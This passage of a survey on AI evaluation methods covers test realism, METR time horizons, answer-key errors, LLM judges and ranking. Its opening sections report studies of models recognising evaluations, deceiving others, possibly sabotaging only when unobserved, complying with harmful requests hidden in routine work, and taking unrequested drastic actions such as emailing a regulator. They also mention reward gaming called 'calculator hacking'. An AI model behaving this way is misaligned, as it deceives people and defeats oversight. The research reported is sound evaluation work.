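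A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes seems to make no difference to its behavior. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents working for different employees had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. Agents that said they suspected an evaluation deceived others at about the same rate as agents that did not say so. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied suspicion directly, because the agents that said nothing may also have suspected an evaluation.

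### Making tests more realistic

A model may recognise a test by its task or by its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these cues using Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the computer for the model being tested. They built a close imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri and used ordinary tasks from their own staff's real sessions. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

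Models could still recognise sabotage tests in the same setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of its runs with reasoning, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but accept that a model might attempt it only when confident of escaping notice. They also argue that suspicion caused by the task is harmless if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. In the formula, *a* would then equal *b*. Developers probably do not yet give models such high-stakes tasks, so nobody can check whether real use would raise the same suspicion.

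Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied how behaviour changes as tests become more realistic. A copy of the tested model criticised each simulated message before it was sent, and the simulator then rewrote the message to look more like real use. The table below shows how three Claude models changed in one version of the experiment, with eleven rounds of criticism per message. The first column is the share of comparisons in which the model found the test more realistic than a real transcript, and the other two are a judge's scores as a percentage of the scale.

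| Model | Test looks more real | Stated suspicion | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24% → 2% | 23% → 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13% → 2% | 10% → 18% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19% → under 1% | 14% → 16% |

The increase for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. The increases for the other two models do not necessarily show that they behaved better in the cruder tests because they recognised them as tests, since the rewriting also changed what the tests asked for. The cruder tests stated the harmful request openly, and the models refused. The realistic tests included it in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often complied even after noting the problem in its reasoning.

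In the main experiment, which used fewer rounds and newer models, concerning behaviour rose in the more realistic tests for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had been drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The realistic tests no longer created that situation. Ahlqvist and colleagues also mention a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realism and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing. Realism clearly affects the result, but these experiments don't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of a different scenario.

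Comparing a test's forecast with what happens after release avoids that ambiguity. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Signs of evaluation awareness were about as common in these replies as in real traffic. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

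The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behave. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

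The method also needs real conversations to start from, so it can estimate how often a chatbot will mislead people about its use of tools, but not how an agent will behave in a job no agent has yet been given.

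## Subject matter: how results, answer keys and graders differ by field

A model's scores differ between subjects partly because it is better at some of them. It may repair a program in minutes, for example, but click on the wrong part of a web page. Scores also differ because answer keys and graders are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Percentages alone don't show how much each cause contributes. A model that scores 70% on both a chemistry test and a programming test also isn't necessarily equally good at both subjects, because one test may be much harder.

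### Measuring tasks in human time

METR gets round differences in difficulty by measuring tasks in human working time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it expects a system to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

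*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)]).

*P* is the chance of success, *h* is the horizon, and *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, which METR mostly finds by paying professionals to attempt it. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by e^*β*, so success falls faster with task length when the slope *β* is larger. On METR's own tasks, the slope averages about 0.6, which gives a multiplier of about 1.8.

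Here are two invented systems that both have a horizon of two hours:

| Task length | Success with *β* = 0.6 | Success with *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 45% |

The horizon is a useful summary for the first system but nearly meaningless for the second, because task length hardly affects whether the second system succeeds.

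A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even within software, much of a task's difficulty depends on things other than its length.

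The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026 a researcher at METR gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extends the method to nine existing benchmarks. If a benchmark had separate scores for groups of questions, such as easy, medium and hard, METR could estimate both the horizon *h* and the slope *β*. If it had only an overall score, that single number couldn't determine both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

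This assumption has little effect when a system succeeds about half the time, but a large effect when it nearly always fails. If every task takes a person four minutes, a system that succeeds on 30% of them has a horizon of 90 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and 34 seconds with a slope of 0.3. For a system that succeeds on 10%, the same change in slope shortens the horizon from 19 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

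Horizons were similar in software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, at roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. METR's software results were therefore not peculiar to its own tasks. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of one to two and a half minutes in computer use.

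OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor clicking may not explain the equally short horizons on the other benchmark, WebArena, where the agent can read the page's structure as text. Horizons for computer use were still growing about as fast as those for software. METR put computer use about two years behind software, since a fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

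The gap in computer use is less certain than the similarity among the other fields, because METR had only an overall score for OSWorld and many of the human times were estimates. But even if the choice of slope made the horizon three times too short, a 40-fold gap would still be about 13-fold.

These ratios describe the models of early 2025. In 2026, METR still refers to this study for other fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In its January note, METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An up-to-date ratio would be hard to calculate even with new data on computer use, because METR warns that its software measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. It added that warning in May 2026 with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

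### When longer tasks are not harder

The time horizon works only if longer tasks are harder. They often are, because a longer task usually has more steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, an agent completes 20 steps in a row 82% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. (Strictly, this gives an exponential curve rather than a logistic one.)

Questions about videos don't have this structure. Someone who asks what colour coat a character wore in two scenes needs two facts, whether the film lasts five minutes or an hour. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The odds of success fell from about 4.5 to 2.1 while the length doubled five or six times, so the slope was only about 0.14 in log-odds per doubling, without correcting for lucky guesses. Extending the curve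 would give a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, although nobody had tested the model on a video that long.

To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video contain the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison, as it did with any benchmark on which more than half the models had a slope below 0.25.

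The length of a video is also a poor measure of human effort, since a person can skip through it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price, though price should be a better measure because expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble its own tasks, and its researcher still had no explanation in January 2026. In such cases METR prefers to report a plain percentage or the amount of money the system would have earned.

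Science questions fall in between. On GPQA-Diamond, questions that took people longer seemed clearly harder for the older GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR suggested investigating whether faulty answer keys partly explain this weak relationship in strong models. A model that has mastered the material will still be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, which can happen on quick and time-consuming questions alike.

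### What wrong keys do to a score

Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong key and *a* the share that a system truly answers correctly. If the system never happens to give the wrong answer that a faulty key demands, its expected score is

*a* · (1 − *w*).

A perfect system therefore scores 1 − *w*. The system is right on a share *a* · *w* of the questions but loses the point anyway. With 5% of the keys wrong:

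| True accuracy | Expected score | Share of recorded failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

A 5% error rate in the answer key matters little when systems get half the questions right, but it accounts for most of the recorded failures when they get nearly all of them right. It also makes progress look smaller than it is. If a developer raises true accuracy from 98% to 99%, the system makes half as many mistakes, but recorded failures fall by only about a seventh, from 6.9% to 5.95%.

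Errors in the answer key that affect every system equally shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking. The ranking can change if one system has memorised the key or makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote it. Such a system can score above 1 − *w*, where *w* is the share of wrong answers in the key. That is the highest score a system can get by answering correctly, so a score above it is grounds for suspicion.

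Faulty tasks affect claims of very high reliability most. According to METR, measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model's success rate to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Error rates found by audit

Even in mathematics, where a proof or calculation can settle a dispute over the answer key, a benchmark may contain many errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems, written and checked by mathematicians, that typically take a researcher hours and sometimes days. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems,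 and that most of the flags were probably valid.

The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of problems had errors. According to the list of changes in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%), and corrected 12 and removed seven of the 50 in the hardest tier (38%).

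If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's announcement as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this when faults affect all systems alike.

The early estimate was probably so low because properly checking such a problem means solving it from scratch, which takes an expert hours. Models that can attempt every problem make disagreements much easier to find. The two figures may also count slightly different kinds of error.

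Software benchmarks replace the answer key with tests that the repaired code must pass. These tests can be so specific that they reject correct code. In the date repair, for example, an agent might fix the function correctly but fail because the tests expect the exact error message from the original repair. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with such flaws from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

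OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 problems, because the audit covered only those on which a strong model had struggled. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient, because a wrong solution that passes counts as a success.

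OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited it too. According to OpenAI, the audit used a pipeline that examined models' attempts and failures for signs of faulty tasks, and the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise makes such checks more urgent because faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as models solve more of the other tasks. If 5% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, they would account for about 7% of failures at a pass rate of 23.3%, but about a quarter (37 of 144) at 80.3%.

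Other agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ-bench, have had similar problems.

For a comparison of fields by a single method, the best evidence is older. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen established benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed any question that was contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly posed:

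| Kind of question | Number in sample | Badly posed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Common-sense reasoning | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| School mathematics | 1,312 | 76 | 6% |
| Reading tables | 200 | 27 | 13.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 750 | 193 | 26% |
| Questions about images | 600 | 352 | 59% |

Badly posed questions were much more common than wrong answers in the key. The researchers removed 310 questions and corrected the answers to only 26, not counting the image questions, for which they rewrote all the answers. One reading question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because someone had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable from the passage. Another question was whether a baby had socks on, which was impossible to tell from the picture. These rates are lower bounds, because the method misses any faulty question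 on which every model's answer matched the key.

The audits found far fewer faults in school mathematics than in reading comprehension, where it is hard to list every acceptable answer. They found more in research mathematics than in either, even though its problems have definite answers. The error rate seems to depend on how open the question is to interpretation and how much work the answer takes to check. This conclusion is rough, because the audits looked for different kinds of fault.

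Vendrow and colleagues attribute more than half of models' failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks to faulty questions. The remaining failures were the models' own mistakes. In one example, a speaker stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the early-2025 models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Translating a benchmark can introduce faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in Icelandic linguistics and language technology checked samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. They found faults in all 250 items sampled from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. They also checked two machine translations of the same science test, ARC, and 20% of sampled items were valid in one and 55% in the other. The sample from WinoGrande,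 which people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items.

In one geography item, the correct answer, the country Turkey, had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird. A model might still guess what the question meant, so not every bad translation leads to a lost point. Agreement among the specialists ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across the benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The lowest value, for HellaSwag, came entirely from disagreement over whether items were flawed or severely flawed.

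### Judges and experts in healthcare

Many tasks have no answer key, because good answers can differ widely. Two good discharge summaries for the same patient, for example, may share few sentences. An evaluator who needs to mark thousands of them will usually use an LLM judge with a marking scheme. The judge's marks are meaningful only if experts would have given similar ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In 13 that reported how often an AI judge agreed with experts, the rate ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. The lowest rate came from GPT-5.2 sorting links between biomedical terms into four categories, and the highest from a panel of four models checking multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. Agreement was also high when judges compared individual statements in a hospital summary with the records (0.89),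 but lower for mental-health counselling (0.73), where the marking criteria were more subjective.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If experts consider 90% of answers safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*(o) − *p*(e)) / (1 − *p*(e)),

where *p*(o) is the observed agreement and *p*(e) is the agreement that chance would produce if each side kept giving its labels at the same overall rates. The undiscriminating judge gets (0.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 51%.

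Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, but a high kappa on ordinary material may not hold on harder material. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked whether medical concepts were valid, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. The lower figure is more relevant to an evaluator who relies on a judge to catch subtle mistakes.

The choice of experts to compare with can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. "At least one expert" is a very lenient standard. Suppose three experts and a judge all decide between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by tossing coins. The judge will match at least one expert with probability

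1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%,

and will match the majority half the time. The actual study may have used more categories or a different number of experts, so its results do not show that the judge was guessing. They do show that the 83% is no evidence that it wasn't.

The two figures also imply that the experts disagreed with one another on at least 32% of the answers. On that share, the judge matched some expert but not the majority, which could happen only if the experts were divided. No judge could have agreed with all the experts on those answers.

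### Judges and experts in German law

In law, researchers have measured more directly how much experts disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on the German scale of 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart. A pass requires 4 points, so the choice of grader could easily decide whether a student passed.

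Nagl and colleagues tested LLM judges against this kind of variation. They used 45 solutions to 15 legal cases. Each case had one solution by a person, one by a person with AI assistance and one by a language model. Three reviewers marked every solution without knowing its origin, using the same 100-point scheme as the judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. The judge was as strict as the reviewers overall, but its mark for a typical solution was about 11 points away from their average. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 24 points apart on average.

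The reviewers' results indicate how good 0.76 is. The reliability of their average mark was 0.84. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a single reviewer,

0.84 / (3 − 2 × 0.84) = 0.64,

and a fourth reviewer of the same quality should then correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other three. On this rough calculation, the judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as another reviewer would have.

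The judge did less well on machine-written solutions, which are the ones it would have to mark in an AI evaluation. Its correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on machine-written ones, though with only 45 solutions, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. A stricter test compared how close the judge and each reviewer came to the mark given by the person who wrote the case. The judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on machine-written ones.

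Five other models also did worse on the machine-written solutions when Nagl and colleagues used them as judges. The problem is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but all six marked the same few solutions, so their results are not independent. One plausible reason is that judges give too much credit for form, since language models write fluent, well-organised answers even when the legal analysis is thin or starts from the wrong statute. Whatever the cause, a judge that marks students' work well may not mark other models' work well.

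### Judges in different languages

Judges have more trouble in languages with little text to train on. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open-weight judges in 27 languages. On more than 12,000 translations from a dataset of African languages, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt. These judges were from older model families, and the strongest current models may do better. We would also need to know how closely human raters agree on the same translations, because a correlation of 0.46 would be respectable if two people correlated at 0.5 but poor if they correlated at 0.9.

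The same text can receive quite different scores if the evaluator translates the AI judge's instructions. Switching the instructions from English to the language of the text raised the Gemma judge's scores by an average of 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the Aya judge's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations could explain part of these changes.

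Mehrabi and colleagues also tested whether a prompt that makes one judge more generous does the same for another. They ranked the prompting methods by the average score each produced, then compared the rankings between judges. For translations in well-resourced languages such as French and German, the rankings correlated at 0.46. In low-resource languages the correlation was 0.04, so a prompt's effect on one judge did not predict its effect on another. An evaluator who has tuned a judge's prompt in English cannot assume that it will work in Hausa, or with a different judge.

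### From one subject to another

A difference between two subjects in a model's scores can come entirely from the marking. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time in both mathematics and counselling. In mathematics, 2% of the keys are wrong, so it scores about 88%. In counselling, the judge accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so the score is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%.

The model appears 13 points worse at counselling, though it is equally good at both subjects. Before comparing the two scores, an evaluator would have to ask experts to mark a sample of answers in each subject, then correct the scores for the errors the experts found. METR reports that even in software, agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole than when it uses automatic tests.

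Systems' rankings carry over better than their scores, at least between closely related tests. Nagl and colleagues used the same judge and marking scheme on a second, larger set of German law cases. Eleven of the twelve systems were the same models on both sets. Their pass rates were all 10 to 27 points lower on the larger set, but none moved more than two places in the ranking by average score.

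The ranking of systems changed with the type of question, even within the same subject. Llama 4 was one of the two weakest systems on both sets of long cases, where GPT-5.4-mini was far ahead of it. But on short yes-or-no questions about German law, Llama 4 answered 77% correctly and GPT-5.4-mini 71%. Recognising the right legal conclusion is evidently a different skill from arguing for it over several pages.

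In generalizability theory, subject matter is a facet, and a benchmark in one subject covers only one condition of that facet. Its results therefore cannot separate general ability from ability in that subject. METR's study of nine benchmarks is valuable because it samples several subjects. Using the study in 2025, one could have estimated that a model with a time horizon of 100 minutes on software tasks had a horizon between tens of minutes and a few hours on contest mathematics. The same estimate would have been badly wrong for using a website.

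Most kinds of work have no such study. METR points out that these benchmarks leave out most of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A high programming score is a reason to test a model in those fields, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do in them.

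## How answers are scored and models ranked

Benchmarks without an answer key rank models in two stages. First, a scorer, often an LLM judge, scores each answer or picks the better of two. Then a ranking rule combines these scores or choices. Changing the scorer or the rule can change which model comes first, even if the models' answers stay the same.

### The limit of a single judge

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each answer by itself on a scale. Anand had nine LLM judges score answers from 42 systems from 0 to 5, repeating the process three times, for about 350,000 judgments in total. The prompts came from three public benchmarks of open-ended questions (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a new set that kept only prompts on which systems' answers differed widely in quality. The group of systems tested on the new set was slightly different.

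The ceiling that applies to a single harness also applies to a single judge. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the generalizability coefficient G can reach at most

σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)),

where σ²(sj) is the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. Anand measured this ceiling with all nine judges, and again with only the six that an evaluator might realistically choose today. The table also gives the number of judges needed to reach a G of 0.80 with 30 prompts, each marked three times.

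| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| New set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The three extra judges were an older model, a deliberately weak one, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. When they are included, MT-Bench looks far too unreliable with one judge. Excluding them raises its reliability to 0.798, just below the conventional minimum of 0.80, although the interval with six judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so that small shortfall is not meaningful. The reliability of a judged benchmark can therefore be interpreted only if the evaluator states which judges it covers. Even the six current judges are a narrow group, because they all came from two model families.

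The marking instructions matter about as much as the judges. Anand first used one generic scheme for every test, then repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own template, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. For the same systems, prompts and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. The change required no additional calls to the judges.

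These ceilings apply to a model together with a particular prompt configuration. For comparing models across configurations, the MT-Bench ceiling with nine judges drops from 0.600 to 0.404.

The software logged an identifier for each response, which revealed that stored replies had made Anand's judges look perfectly consistent. In another fault, some reasoning models returned nothing when the token limit left room only for a score, so they dropped out of the panel without an error message.

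Human judges also disagree about particular systems, often more than LLM judges do. Among LLM judges scoring a set of article summaries, this disagreement was 7 to 13% as large as the real differences between systems, compared with 34% among experts and 67% among crowd workers who marked the same summaries. But LLM judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Moving from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised G from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges picked out 23 to 32% of the experts' top three systems, where chance would give 19%. These results come from one old summarisation task and may not apply to other kinds of writing.

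### Rotating the judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) also measured the disagreement. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the same five judged the answers. Each column below gives one judge's average marks out of 10.

| Model | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
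| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each rank first under at least one judge. Qwen, the weakest model by consensus, ties for first when it marks its own answers. But judges' preference for their own answers may not be the main cause of disagreement. In Anand's data, it explained less than 5% of σ²(sj).

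Zhu and colleagues find that the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score when one judge marks one answer to each question. The effect on rankings is smaller because some judges are stricter than others, and strictness cancels out when the same judge marks every model. Based on the averages in the table, about 60% of the variance between judges is strictness that applies equally to all five models. The other 40% is interaction between judge and model, which can change the order.

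The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges, so that the first marks one answer, the second marks the next, and so on. If each judge marks equally often, its average leniency or strictness relative to the panel cancels out. Rotation needs no more calls than using a single judge. It also makes better use of those calls than having all five judges mark the same answer, because five calls cover five answers instead of one.

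With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 51% of repeated samples. The rate was 33% when a randomly chosen judge marked each answer, 27% when all five judges marked the same answer, and 20% with rotation. These rates are high partly because the top three models' average scores from the panel are within 0.14 points of one another. On MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health support, a single judge disagreed with the panel about the winner in 20% of samples, while every method that used several judges agreed with the panel.

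Rotating the judges can only reproduce the full panel's scores, so if all five judges favor long answers, those answers will still score higher on average. Anand found that answer length explained 13 to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, though longer answers may sometimes have been better.

Rankings from a panel of models are also more reliable than the panel's scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies rate 1,946 calls between company managers and financial analysts on 13 measures. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.52. When the seven models' ratings were averaged, the reliability of the rankings reached 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but the reliability of the scores themselves reached 0.80 on only five. An evaluator who compares scores with a fixed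 threshold therefore needs a larger panel than one who only ranks systems.

### Pairwise comparison and the first answer's advantage

A judge can choose the better of two answers instead of marking each one separately. Anand tested this pairwise method by having four judges compare each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. Every comparison ran twice in each order. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.

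Part of the reason is probably that a pairwise judge has no scale to interpret. Two pointwise judges may agree on every ranking, but if one gives marks from 1 to 5 and the other only from 3 to 4, the gaps between systems differ, and the analysis counts that as disagreement. The range of systems, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, also helped, though the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974 without the 2023 models.

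A ceiling close to 1 doesn't mean that one judge can detect small differences. In this test, the variance from particular judges favouring particular systems was 0.0011, with win rates as proportions. The smallest detectable difference with one judge and unlimited prompts is therefore

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092,

or about 9 percentage points. With the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard it is 10.1 points. G is high because the systems in the test were mostly much further apart than that.

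The pairwise method also introduces position bias. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. At that rate, two equally good systems would each win about 54% of comparisons when shown first and 46% when shown second. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the effect.

Always showing each system's answer first does not fully correct for order. The average advantage of coming first cancels between systems, but in Anand's test the advantage varied from system to system, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation must be chance, because the analysis used about 20 prompts per system. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit that compared systems with an LLM judge had controlled for order. The rate among pairwise studies may be higher, because the audit included pointwise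 studies, where order doesn't matter.

### Published gains and detectable gains

Anand also collected the improvements that researchers had claimed on judged benchmarks. Sixty were measured on pointwise scales that could be converted to 0–5, and the median improvement among these was 0.28 points. With the number of prompts each benchmark normally uses, the smallest difference that one judge could detect in a single run ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across benchmarks.

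Most of those sixty claims came from tests that Anand had not measured, so the comparison is loose. It is fairest for the 17 claims on MT-Bench itself. The median claimed difference there was 0.17 points, and all 17 were smaller than the detectable difference of 0.54.

The improvements may still be real, but one such test could not establish them. The threshold is also high because it includes the weak and outdated judges. On MT-Bench, σ²(s) was 0.044, so a ceiling of 0.600 implies that σ²(sj), the variance from disagreement between judges, was about 0.029. A detectable difference of 0.54 implies a total error variance of about 0.038, which leaves 0.009 for everything else. Using only the six current judges would lower the threshold to roughly 0.39 points, assuming nothing changed except the judges' disagreement. If a claim is limited to one named judge's scores, σ²(sj) no longer counts as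 error and the threshold would be about 0.26. The median claimed improvement is smaller than both of these thresholds.

Claims based on pairwise comparisons did little better. The median of 53 published gains in win rate was 7 points, and 70% of the gains were too small for one judge to detect. Systems close in rank are especially hard to tell apart. In the pointwise data, a single judge would put two neighbouring systems from the top ten in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time.

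An evaluator with a fixed number of judgments should usually divide them among several judges rather than run one judge repeatedly. For 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, Anand's best design uses 30 prompts, four judges and one run.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people see two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one or call a tie. No two models need to meet the same opponents, so a plain count of wins would be unfair. The leaderboard instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one rating, *θ*, and assumes that

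*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*θ*(A) − *θ*(B))]).

The difference between two models' ratings is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes, and B beats C in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so each gap in rating is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The gaps add, so A is rated 2 ln(7/3) = 1.69 above C, which means odds of 49 to 9. The rating method predicts that A will beat C in 84% of votes, even if the two have never been compared directly.

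The better-known Elo system, from chess, estimates such ratings by updating them after each match. If it gives model A a 70% chance of winning and A wins, A's rating rises by 0.3 times a fixed step. If A loses, its rating falls by 0.7 times the step. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches, unlike ratings from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once.

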